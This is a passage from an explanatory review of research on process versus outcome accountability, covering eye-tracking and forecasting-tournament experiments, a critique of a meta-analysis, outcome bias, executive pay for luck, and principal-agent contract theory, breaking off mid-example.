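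Eye-tracking recorded what participants looked at, for how long, and how often they moved between pieces of information. Process-accountable participants searched more thoroughly. The diagram directed people's attention to the relevant figures, so they needed to search less. It helped even though it drew curved relationships as straight lines. It gave process-accountable participants no further advantage, perhaps because they were already finding the relevant figures on their own. An organization that wants to keep judging people on outcomes might therefore get much of the benefit of process accountability by giving them a better guide to the information.

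### When it pays to ignore information

A thorough search is useful when most of the information matters, but sometimes people do better by ignoring most of it. Suppose a lender compares two applicants on four cues weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1, and repayment history is the cue weighted 8. If only one applicant has a clean history, the lender can choose that applicant without checking the other three cues, because their weights add up to only 7.

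The strategy psychologists call Take The Best uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options, whereas a weighted additive strategy considers every cue. Simple strategies can predict well when people do not know how much weight each cue deserves, because estimating all the weights from limited experience introduces errors. But relying on one cue may seem careless to an evaluator, so process accountability could discourage people from using Take The Best even when it would predict well.

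Sluga designed an experiment to investigate this possibility. In one version of the task, weighing all the cues led to accurate decisions and Take The Best did poorly. In the other version, the reverse was true. Participants could not tell at first which version they had, so they had to adapt using feedback on their accuracy. Preliminary evidence suggested that outcome-accountable people may adapt faster when ignoring information improves accuracy. If this holds up, process accountability may have done better in some experiments partly because their designers chose tasks in which most of the information was useful.

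Another of Sluga's studies looked at professional loan officers, who decide slowly, with a lot of money at stake, and often have to justify their decisions. Sluga tracked the officers' eyes while they made lending decisions and used statistical models to identify each officer's strategy. A strategy of weighing and adding all the cues described their decisions better than Take The Best did. In earlier research, experienced people in less accountable jobs, such as airport officers choosing which passengers to search, had mostly relied on simple strategies. Accountability may explain the difference, but so may time, since airport officers make hundreds of quick decisions a day.

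### Why might process accountability help?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the advantage of process over outcome accountability, and these have different practical consequences. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that people may judge worse because answering for results they cannot fully control is stressful. This explanation is plausible, but it went untested for two decades, until Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on idea generation*, measured stress in 73 people who were generating ideas for a product. Stress was similar under both kinds of accountability. As of 2021, Sluga knew of no other study that had measured it. Stress may still matter in organizations, because a laboratory task cannot reproduce the fear of losing a job, but nothing so far suggests that it explains the laboratory results.

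Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also proposed that process accountability guides people by drawing their attention to how to judge well, while under outcome accountability people know only that they should be right. Sluga finds this implausible for most experiments, because participants don't learn what the evaluator considers good reasoning. Guidance can have a large effect when people receive it. In the investment experiment, the diagram raised the share of outcome-accountable participants who found the best amount from 5% to about 30%. But process-accountable participants who had no diagram did just as well, and their only guidance was the request for a justification.

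The best-supported explanation is that process accountability makes people examine information more carefully. The eye movements in the investment experiment fit this explanation, as do the attentive interview judges and the better explicit knowledge in Sluga's replication. Other findings don't fit it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference between process and outcome accountability in which information people looked up, although process-accountable people used more of it in their judgments. Hoffmann and colleagues found no change in strategy, and in an earlier study with a different task, Sluga found almost identical levels of analytical thinking in the two groups. Process accountability may encourage deeper thinking only in some tasks, or only among people who would otherwise have put in little effort.

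Patil and colleagues suspect another explanation, that experimenters treated process-accountable participants with more respect. If so, a hostile process review could do harm, and a respectful conversation about results could help. Sluga suggests testing this by collecting the instructions from past experiments, having independent readers rate how respectful or controlling they seem, and checking whether the ratings predict the size of the effects. Until someone does this, respect has not been established as a cause of the laboratory results, though it is still a good reason to word evaluations carefully.

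Hoffmann and colleagues raise the possibility that process accountability has no benefit and that outcome accountability does harm in elemental tasks. Their own null results fit this interpretation, as does the scatter that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found under outcome accountability. The interview experiment is evidence against it, because process accountability seems to have improved attention and validity there in its own right. Many studies in this area lack the control group that would help settle the question.

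### Nine experiments in one average

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022), a meta-analysis, statistically combined nine experiments from seven papers, with 1,080 participants in total. It expressed each result as a standardized difference between the process-accountable and outcome-accountable groups. A negative number means the outcome-accountable group performed better.

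| Experiments | Average difference | 95% interval | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 | No clear difference |
| Six with complex tasks | −0.48 | −0.62 to −0.33 | Outcome-accountable |
| Three with simple tasks | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.20 | Process-accountable |

Sharon and colleagues conclude that outcome accountability is better for complex tasks and process accountability for simple ones. They argue that preparing to justify a process takes mental effort, which people can spare on a simple task but which may overwhelm them on a complex one.

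The results of the nine experiments differ widely, which their average doesn't show. Sharon and colleagues report heterogeneity of 96%, meaning that almost all the variation between the results goes beyond what chance would produce. They calculated this from a statistic called Q, which was 180 but would be around 8 if all nine experiments measured the same effect and differed only by chance. The published interval is narrow because the calculation appears to treat the experiments as repeated measurements of a single effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, allowing for real differences between the experiments would make the interval about five times as wide. The average is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of accountability are equally good. Process accountability may be much better than outcome accountability in some settings and much worse in others.

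Task complexity does not fully explain the disagreement. Heterogeneity was still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones. The simple group had only three experiments, so one unusual result could change its average substantially.

The complexity ratings are also open to question. Two doctoral candidates in nursing scored each task from 0 to 3 on how many actions it required, how much those actions had to be coordinated, and how much the task changed along the way. No task scored above 1 on any dimension, so even the tasks counted as complex, those with a total of 2 or 3, scored low on all three. The raters agreed closely, but they may not have measured the property that matters. They gave de Langhe's phone task the highest total, tied with forecasting world events, although de Langhe and colleagues regard elemental tasks as relatively simple and found their process advantage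 in such tasks.

Two of the nine results come from a 2017 paper by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, whose participants predicted how job applicants would perform in work that required either abstract thinking or orderly procedures. The first task was classed as complex and the second as simple, although their scores differed by only one point (2 versus 1). The researchers also wanted to know what happens when process-accountable people have an unsuitable method to follow, so the difference between the two results may have more to do with the method than with complexity.

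The table of included studies appears to contain errors. It lists 207 outcome-accountable and 215 process-accountable participants for the second trial of a computer simulation by Davis and colleagues, the same numbers it gives for a forecasting tournament. The first trial had only 90 people. For the interview experiment, it lists 80 outcome-accountable participants and no process-accountable ones, which would make a comparison impossible. The rows add up to 1,362 people instead of 1,080, and replacing the second trial's 422 with 90 gives 1,030. The width of the overall interval fits a total of about 1,080 better than 1,362, so the errors may be confined to the table.

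The nine results may not be independent either. Sharon and colleagues describe the two simulation trials as separate experiments, but the table labels them as the first and second time through the same task. If the same people took part in both, counting them as different people overstates the strength of the evidence.

The selection of studies also matters because there are so few. Sharon and colleagues had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's paper because it lacked the necessary averages and standard deviations. The investment experiment is also missing, although it appeared in 2019 and the search ran to November 2020. Both studies' results favored process accountability, and the investment task was arguably more complex than predicting the popularity of phones.

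Sharon and colleagues suggest outcome accountability for nurses in hospitals and intensive care, and process accountability for nurses doing more routine work in the community, though they acknowledge that the studies were few, of moderate quality and very different from one another. None of the nine experiments involved health professionals or took place in a workplace. The forecasting tournament, which is the closest to real professional judgment, supplied 422 of the 1,080 participants, so the apparent advantage of outcome accountability in complex tasks depends heavily on its results.

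## Which kind of accountability produced better forecasts in a ten-month tournament?

Outcome accountability produced better forecasts than process accountability, though the advantage was modest. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two, and a hybrid of them, among 1,850 people who forecast world events for ten months. Earlier experiments had mostly lasted a single session and used tasks in which chance mattered little and a sound method usually led to the right answer. Forecasters have no such method for predicting, for example, whether Russia will annex more of Ukraine, and they may have to be wrong for a while before finding an approach that works.

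### The forecasters and their training

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored tournaments to find better ways of predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, one of five competing research teams, included Tetlock and Mellers and ran the accountability experiment in the fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015. Its forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 1, 2015. They gave probabilities, could add written explanations, and could change their forecasts until a question resolved.

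Most of the forecasters were men (78%), nearly all had a college degree, and 39% had taken part the year before. The researchers randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Within each condition, about a third worked alone and the rest joined teams of about 13, whose members could share forecasts and reasons. Sharon and colleagues counted 422 people in their meta-analysis, which matches the number of process and outcome forecasters who worked alone. Another 806 people in those two conditions worked in teams.

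All three groups first took a 90-minute online course in a set of guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW. The six guidelines in CHAMPS cover general forecasting, and the four in KNOW cover politics.

| Guideline | Advice to forecasters |
|---|---|
| **C**omparison classes | Find similar past cases and see how often the event happened |
| **H**unt for information | Search for evidence that bears on the question |
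| **A**djust | Revise the forecast as news arrives and time passes |
| **M**odels | Look for mathematical or statistical models of past patterns |
| **P**ost-mortems | Review earlier forecasts, both good and bad |
| **S**elect effort | Work hardest where the effort is likeliest to pay off |
| **K**now the power players | Work out what leaders want and what they are able to do |
| **N**orms and protocols | Check the laws and institutional rules that apply |
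| **O**ther perspectives | Consider pressure from below, such as popular movements |
| **W**ildcards | Allow for events that nobody can foresee |

A forecaster using comparison classes for the North Korean question might count how many recent ten-month periods included a long-range test and start from that frequency before reading any news.

### How the researchers scored process

Chang and colleagues aimed for something between a strict checklist and an open request for reasons. They told process-accountable forecasters that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores. Each forecaster received a process score from 0 to 100, based half on measures of activity and half on other forecasters' opinions.

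To choose the activity measures, the researchers looked for behavior that had gone with accuracy in the previous three years. They settled on four measures:

- the average number of forecasts a person made on each question
- the average number of web links in each written explanation
- the number of clicks on news stories within the forecasting site
- the number of "key comments", which were explanations that the writer had marked as especially useful

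These measures had equal weight. The researchers used logarithms, so doubling a small count earned about as much as doubling a large one. The lowest-scoring forecaster received 0 points for activity and the highest received 50. Forecasters in teams had some additional measures, such as votes for teammates' comments. Research on the earlier tournaments somewhat supported this approach. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists frequent updating and time spent deliberating among the predictors of accuracy.

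For the other half of the score, forecasters from a separate part of the tournament read the key comments without seeing the writers' names or probabilities. They rated each comment from 1 to 5 on how much it helped with their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. The average comment received about 11 ratings. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 50. A forecaster with 25 points for activity and 40 for comments would score 65, regardless of how accurate the forecasts were.

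Process-accountable forecasters received their scores monthly. For the first three months, they saw examples of good comments instead of their own peer ratings, which the researchers were still checking. They could see how each question turned out but received a breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season. Outcome-accountable forecasters received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked. Hybrid forecasters received both kinds of score, and each counted for half of their evaluation.

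### Averaged forecasts and individual forecasts

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and compared the accuracy of these averages on 135 questions. For each Brier score, the last column of the table shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to earn that score.

| Accountability | Brier score of the averaged forecast | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
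|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | 0.277 | 63% |
| **Hybrid** | 0.297 | 61% |
| **Process** | 0.330 | 59% |

The outcome and hybrid groups both did significantly better than the process group. Chang and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.23 between outcome and process, which is small by convention. But the standard deviation used to calculate it measures how much scores varied from question to question, and some questions are much harder than others, so we can't use it to estimate how often an outcome-accountable person would beat a process-accountable one.

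The gap between the kinds of accountability was smaller for individual forecasters than for the averages. Process-accountable forecasters' Brier scores were about 0.018 worse than those of outcome-accountable forecasters, which was barely significant. There was no significant difference in absolute distance, which adds up the errors without squaring them. Hybrid forecasters did about as well as outcome-accountable ones. Belonging to a team mattered more than the kind of accountability, improving individual Brier scores by about 0.028.

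The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, provides stronger evidence of a difference between individuals, using one average score per forecaster. Process-accountable forecasters scored about a tenth of a standard deviation worse than outcome-accountable forecasters who reported using the same number of guidelines. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

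Two groups' averaged forecasts can differ in accuracy more than their individual members do, because averaging cancels out more error when people disagree. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 90% chance and another gave it 50%. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, but their averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.18. Two forecasters who both said 64% would also score about 0.26 each, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't improve on that. If the guidelines led process-accountable people to think more alike, their averaged forecasts would be less accurate even if each person was nearly as accurate as an outcome-accountable forecaster. This is a guess, since the published results don't show how much forecasts varied within each group.

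### Did process accountability lead at first?

Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to do better early in the tournament and worse later. They reasoned that following guidelines would help forecasters new to the task avoid common mistakes and find useful information. Outcome-accountable forecasters had learned the same guidelines, but following them would not excuse a bad result, and the pressure to predict something unpredictable might make them struggle.

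The researchers expected the guidelines to become a constraint over time. People who must show they are following good practice may monitor themselves too closely and have little reason to try anything else, while people judged on accuracy can drop a method that isn't working. Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulation experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed.

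The table shows the estimated gap in accuracy between process-accountable and outcome-accountable forecasters in the statistical models from *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. A positive number means that process-accountable forecasters were less accurate.

| Measure | Gap at the start | Added over the life of a question | Added over the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Averaged forecasts, Brier score** | +0.021 | +0.042 | +0.012 |
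| **Averaged forecasts, absolute distance** | −0.015 | +0.121 | +0.104 |
| **Individuals, Brier score** | +0.001 | Not analyzed | +0.041 |
| **Individuals, absolute distance** | −0.008 | Not analyzed | +0.055 |

The early lead for process accountability mostly did not appear. On the Brier score, the process group's averaged forecasts were worse from the start, while individuals in the two groups began about equal. The only significant early lead was on absolute distance for averaged forecasts, and it was tiny. Absolute distance also rewards exaggeration, which the Brier score does not. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an absolute distance of 0.84 from reporting 70%, but a better 0.60 from reporting 100%. A small lead on this measure may therefore reflect more extreme forecasts rather than better ones.

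The prediction about later performance had more support. On a question early in the season, the gap in averaged Brier scores grew from about 0.02 when the question opened to about 0.06 when it closed. Among individuals, the process group had fallen behind by about 0.04 on the latest questions. The exact figures are less certain than they look, because the models don't seem to account for consistent differences in accuracy between people, or between groups on particular questions. But the gap widened for both individuals and averages.

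It's less clear why the gap widened. Chang and colleagues attribute it to learning by trial and error, but they did not observe whether outcome-accountable forecasters tried more approaches. Dropout may also have contributed. About 85% of outcome-accountable forecasters stayed to the end, compared with 80% of process-accountable ones. If the averages still included dropouts' old forecasts, the process group would have fallen further behind as the news changed. Dropout could instead have narrowed the gap if the least accurate forecasters were the most likely to quit. The process group would then have lost more of them, making its later scores on new questions look better than they should.

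### Explanations that changed other people's minds

Process accountability did have a clear advantage in sharing knowledge. Readers of the key comments could update their own forecasts and say which comment had persuaded them. Comments by process-accountable forecasters led to an update in 10.6% of readings, compared with 9.9% for hybrid forecasters and 8.2% for outcome-accountable forecasters.

In one example from the supplement, forecasters estimated the chance that anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before March 2015. One forecaster put it at 15% and wrote a detailed comment about the number of aircraft required, the cost of about $1 billion a month, and Russia's opposition. A reader of the comment lowered their own estimate from 30% to 15%. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the change improved the reader's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.045.

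Across all three groups, updates made readers more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement per update was about the same whichever group the comment came from. A thousand readings of process-accountable comments would produce about 106 updates, compared with about 82 for outcome-accountable comments. Process-accountable comments helped readers more because they persuaded them more often, although the guidance in them was no better.

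Readers also rated process-accountable comments as more useful, by 0.17 points on the five-point scale. This advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for comment length and the number of guidelines writers reported using. Longer comments may contain more useful facts, or readers may rate them higher because they look thorough. More accurate forecasters tended to write comments that readers found more useful, but the correlation was only 0.27. Usefulness ratings therefore account for about 7% of the variation in accuracy, so they are a weak basis for judging who forecasts well.

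An intelligence agency might still value the gain in persuasion, because its analysts have to explain their conclusions to decision-makers. But in this experiment the gain benefited readers outside the three groups. If sharing better explanations had also made process-accountable teams more accurate, working in a team should have helped them catch up with outcome-accountable teams. The effect of accountability did not differ significantly between teams and people working alone.

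### Was the comparison fair?

Chang and colleagues also compared accountable forecasters with unaccountable ones. The averaged forecasts of the unaccountable group scored 0.411, far worse than the 0.282 of an outcome-accountable comparison group. The researchers conclude that accountability improves forecasting, and that outcome accountability is about twice as effective as process accountability. The evidence for these conclusions is much weaker than for the difference between process and outcome accountability, because the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters came from a separate competition with looser entry requirements, used a different website, and received neither training nor feedback. The researchers describe random assignment within that competition in their methods section, but state in their results section that assignment to the unaccountable group was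 not random.

The researchers tried to rule out training as the explanation for the unaccountable group's poor result by comparing outcome-accountable forecasters who had taken the course with others who hadn't. The trained group's average scored 0.277 and the untrained group's 0.269, so training probably isn't the explanation, but differences in recruitment or feedback could be. The experiment therefore leaves open whether process accountability is better than no accountability, as did the laboratory studies.

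Forecasters were randomly assigned to process or outcome accountability, which makes the comparison between the two more trustworthy. But the groups also received different feedback. Outcome-accountable forecasters learned how accurate they were about three times a month, while process-accountable forecasters had to infer their accuracy from how questions turned out. Some of the outcome group's advantage may have come from seeing accuracy scores, which an organization could show its analysts without judging them on accuracy. The hybrid group's results fit this explanation, because its members saw their accuracy scores and did about as well as outcome-accountable individuals. But accuracy also counted for half of the hybrid score, so the results also fit the explanation that people forecast better when they are evaluated on accuracy.

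A different process score might also have done better. The one used rewarded comments for applying any of the guidelines. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training in the guidelines improved individual Brier scores by 7% in the fourth year and by 6% to 12% over the series, but only one guideline, comparison classes, had a statistically clear association with better forecasts. The political guidelines as a group had no such association, and people who reported post-mortems did worse, probably because they tended to hold them after bad forecasts.

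The activity measures have a similar problem. Updating often and following links may have predicted accuracy in earlier years because people who cared about a question did both. Rewarding the activity doesn't necessarily make anyone care more or think better. Chang, Chen and colleagues also found that frequent updating was much more weakly linked to accuracy in the third and fourth years than in the first two. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated activity scores, but not which behaviors counted. This secrecy made it harder to collect points by clicking on links, but forecasters with low scores couldn't tell what to change.

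In all three groups, forecasters who reported using more guidelines were more accurate, and by about the same amount in each group. This is some evidence that process-accountable forecasters weren't merely reporting guidelines they hadn't really applied, since such reports should not go with better forecasts. It doesn't show that using more guidelines would make a person more accurate, because more capable or diligent forecasters may have used more of them.

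The instructions may have confused forecasters. In the supplement's copy of the letter to process-accountable forecasters, the first sentence describes a condition in which the researchers judge people on accuracy, but the rest of the letter explains process scores. The mismatch may be a copying error. If forecasters received the letter in this form, some may have believed that accuracy counted, which would have made the two groups more alike than the researchers intended.

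The tournament also suited outcome accountability. It had more than 130 questions with clear answers, many of which arrived within weeks or months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes repeatedly and good and bad luck had time to average out. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold with less feedback, as when forecasts take years to resolve. The stakes were also low, since participants received gift certificates of up to $250 for taking part and poor forecasters risked a low ranking but not their jobs. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people forecast when they fear being fired for a mistake.

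### Later evidence

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or an independent reanalysis of its data. Welton Chang, the lead author, studied accountability further in a dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), which reached a more cautious conclusion than the tournament paper. In its studies, accountability generally did not improve performance on politically charged tasks or tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made it worse, though certain kinds of accountability helped in some contexts. Forecasting world politics is politically charged and involves a lot of chance, so the tournament's result may depend on features such as its frequent feedback.

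A useful replication would show every forecaster the same accuracy scores on the same schedule and vary only which scores counted toward their evaluation. If the advantage of outcome accountability disappeared, organizations could get most of its benefit by scoring forecasts and telling people the results. A remaining advantage would strengthen the case for judging forecasters on accuracy, at least where outcomes are known quickly.

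## How much do outcomes tell an evaluator about the quality of decisions?

A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a decision, but evaluators tend to give it a lot of weight. A long record of outcomes is much better evidence, provided the cases don't all depend on the same piece of luck. The forecasting tournament had more than 130 questions, so luck could average out across them. A board reviewing a merger, or a hospital reviewing an operation, may have only one result.

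### Outcome bias

People show outcome bias when they rate a decision as better or worse because of a result the decider could not have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man had died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in their result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

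Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successful decisions higher.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out, but gambles leave less room for that suspicion. In the third experiment, 40 students judged a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. They rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he had declined it. Students rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have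 won.

In the last experiment, students in Baron's class on decision making imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary deck. Drawing a red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, and drawing a black card is a reason to switch, so a classmate who lost the first draw had a better reason to switch than one who won. But 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner decide for them in future, and only one became less willing. For the loser, three of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

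In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered experiment with 692 people recruited online. Each participant read only one version, much as a real evaluator knows only what happened. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (Cohen's d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). By convention, the first effect is large and the second is close to large. The experiment confirms that the bias is real, but it used a single scenario, so it doesn't show how large the bias is in other settings.

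In the replication, unlike in the original, only 44 participants (about 6%) said that an evaluator should ignore the outcome. Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. Even so, many people may not regard outcome bias as a mistake, and telling them to ignore results may not work. Even the 44 who thought outcomes irrelevant rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (d = 0.64).

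Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the decider knew things the evaluator doesn't. A loan officer's file on a bakery might omit that the owner avoided questions about debts. If the bakery defaults, it is more likely that the officer overlooked such a warning sign, so the evaluator's opinion of the decision should fall a little. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants knew everything relevant that the decider had known, so the outcome added no evidence about the decision's quality.

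Outcome bias is a problem for process accountability because an evaluator who knows how a decision turned out may judge the result while believing that they are judging the reasoning. The simplest remedy is to have someone rate the record of the decision before the result arrives, or to use a reviewer who doesn't know the result. When that is impossible, directing attention to the decider's reasons may help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which evaluators showed less outcome bias after the researchers made the decider's intentions more prominent.

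### Do boards pay chief executives for luck?

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, found that chief executives' pay rose as much with a dollar of luck as with a dollar of company performance in general. They defined luck as observable changes in performance that the executive could not control. Company boards rewarded this luck even though they have more at stake than students in an experiment and can hire advisers to help them separate luck from skill.

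To separate luck from skill, researchers first estimate how a company's results usually move with outside conditions. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (Daniel, Li and Naveen, 2020) uses the returns of the company's industry and of the whole stock market. If these predict a 15% gain for a shipping company in a year when its stock rises 20%, the method counts the 15% as luck and the remaining 5% as skill. Researchers then measure how executives' pay responds to each. The "skill" part also includes any luck they couldn't observe, such as a storm that sank a competitor's ship, so it can overstate how much the executive controlled.

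Pay for luck is not clear evidence of outcome bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan found less of it in better-governed companies and argue that some executives have gained control of the process that sets their pay. Their boards may know that the company was lucky. A board can also have a good reason not to remove all luck from pay. An oil executive whose pay did not depend on the price of oil would have less reason to consider that price when deciding where to drill.

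Earlier studies also reported that boards reward executives for good luck without penalizing them equally for bad luck. Daniel and colleagues tested this using data on American companies from 1992 to 2014. They identified at least 17 choices a researcher must make in such an analysis and tried over 200 combinations. They found no such asymmetry. The usual method reproduced the earlier result, but the result disappeared when they made small changes or used data from 2002 onward. Their finding concerns only the difference between good and bad luck, so it does not contradict the original finding that executives are paid for luck.

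### How many outcomes does an evaluator need?

Suppose each forecaster has a true level of skill, meaning the average score they would earn over an endless supply of questions. Their score on any one question is this level plus some noise, which is independent from question to question. Let s be the standard deviation of true skill among forecasters, and e the standard deviation of the noise on one question. Averaging over n questions leaves skill unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by n. The reliability of the average is the share of the variance between forecasters that comes from skill:

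reliability = s² / (s² + e²/n) = n·s² / (n·s² + e²)

As an invented example, suppose s is 0.03 and e is 0.25 on the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. The last column of the table compares two forecasters whose true skill differs by 0.03, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

| Questions | Reliability | Chance that the better forecaster has the better average |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 53% |
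| **10** | 13% | 61% |
| **70** | 50% | 76% |
| **137** | 66% | 84% |

Picking the better of two forecasters by their scores on one question is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Even after 137 questions, the most anyone in the tournament could answer, the worse forecaster still has the better score about one time in six.

The noise in this example is not unusually large. If a forecaster correctly gives every event a 75% chance, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.43. Forecasters who answer the same questions share much of this luck, so it partly cancels when an evaluator compares them. Comparing people who answered different questions is harder, because some may have had easier ones.

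Reliability also determines how far an evaluator should trust an impressive record. If skill and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of someone's true advantage is their observed advantage multiplied by the reliability. A forecaster who beats the average by 0.05 probably has a true advantage of only about 0.006 if the record covers ten questions, and about 0.033 if it covers 137.

An imperfect process score can therefore be more informative than a short record of outcomes. If peer ratings correlated as strongly with true skill in this example as they did with accuracy in the tournament (0.27), they would be about as informative as scores on five questions. An organization that sees one outcome a year would need about five years to learn as much from results.

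These figures assume that the luck on each question is independent, which is often false. Ten questions about a war may all depend on whether a ceasefire holds, and someone who happened to expect the ceasefire will look skilled ten times over. If the noise on any two questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, 137 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and reliability falls from 66% to 12%. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. An evaluator should therefore consider how many independent sources of luck affected a record, as well as how many questions it covers.

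### The economic case for using both

Weak evidence can still be worth using. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out when extra information improves a contract that pays people for results. In his model, an employer cannot see how hard an employee works, only a result that depends on both effort and luck. Paying for results gives the employee a reason to work hard but also exposes them to luck, and an employee who dislikes risk will demand higher average pay to accept that.

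A second piece of information can reduce this problem. Holmström explained in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that such information is valuable if and only if it shows something about what the employee did that the result does not already show. Even very noisy information can be useful. In his insurance example, a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should make the homeowner pay part of any loss, to encourage precautions, but this should be a fixed amount because the size of the loss gives no further evidence of how careful the homeowner was.

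This result favors hybrid accountability for the loan officer. The file contains evidence of care that repayment alone doesn't provide, and repayment is evidence about anything the file leaves out. Pure process accountability would be best only if the evaluator could see everything relevant that the officer did, as the students could with the physician.

Holmström also argues from the model that evaluators should use the most informative measure available, even if this means judging people partly on things they can't control, which some consider unfair. A loan officer can't control colleagues' loans, but their default rates show how bad the economy was. If 10% of the officer's loans default in a year when similar officers lose 12%, the comparison removes some bad luck from the evaluation. But such comparisons may also lead people to stop helping colleagues they are competing against.

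Holmström's result establishes that an informative signal deserves some weight, but the weight may be small. In a simpler version of the model, where pay rises in a straight line with results, the employee's best share of each extra dollar is

share = 1 / (1 + r·σ²·c)

Here r measures how much the employee dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the result, and c measures how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. Pay should depend less on results when luck affects them more. If r and c are both 1, for example, the best share is a half when the variance is 1 and a tenth when it is 9.

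The original theorem also assumes that the employee is mainly tempted to work slightly less. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, show how it can fail when the temptation is different. Suppose a manager might spend the company's money on a pet project that is unlikely to succeed. Hours in the office are evidence about laziness, but recording them has no value here because the manager can work long hours on the wrong project. Auditing the project does have value. An organization should therefore choose process measures that detect the mistakes its people are likely to make.

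In Holmström's model, extra information never does harm, because the employer can write a contract that ignores it. Outcome bias is one reason to doubt that real evaluators can ignore information in this way. People also change their behavior when they know what an evaluator will see, and two later models show how this can make a measure harmful.

### Rewarding only what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered employees who divide their attention among several tasks. Suppose an analyst splits 40 hours a week between making forecasts, which the agency scores, and briefing colleagues, which nobody measures. If the analyst finds both equally pleasant, even a small bonus for accuracy is a reason to spend all 40 hours on forecasts. When the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonus, even though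 the agency can measure accuracy well.

Holmström's earlier result implies that a contract should include a good measure of effort. The 1991 result differs because an employee who is paid for one task gives up a possible bonus with every hour spent on the other. Employers can encourage unmeasured work by finding a way to reward it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. The tournament fits this reasoning, since forecasters who were accountable only for accuracy wrote comments that changed fewer readers' minds.

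The case for a fixed salary depends on the strong assumptions that the tasks compete for the same limited attention and that the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus. If briefing colleagues also improves the analyst's own forecasts, rewarding accuracy may encourage both. An employer may also be able to split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. But an agency can't always separate making a forecast from explaining it.

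The argument applies to process measures as well as outcome measures, because the risk comes from rewarding only part of a job. A manager who counts the sources in each report, for example, may get more sources but less thought about them, which is a form of cosmetic compliance.

### When watching experts makes them conform

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that an evaluator can get worse advice by watching what experts recommend. In his model, experts care only about seeming able. They don't know how able they are, and the evaluator cannot pay them according to results.

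One of Prat's examples works as follows if we imagine the experts as investment advisers. A stock is equally likely to rise or fall. Half of all advisers are good, which means that they always recognize a coming rise but can only guess when the stock is going to fall. The other half guess every time. If all advisers honestly reported what their analysis suggested, a client who saw both the prediction and the result would put these chances on an adviser being good:

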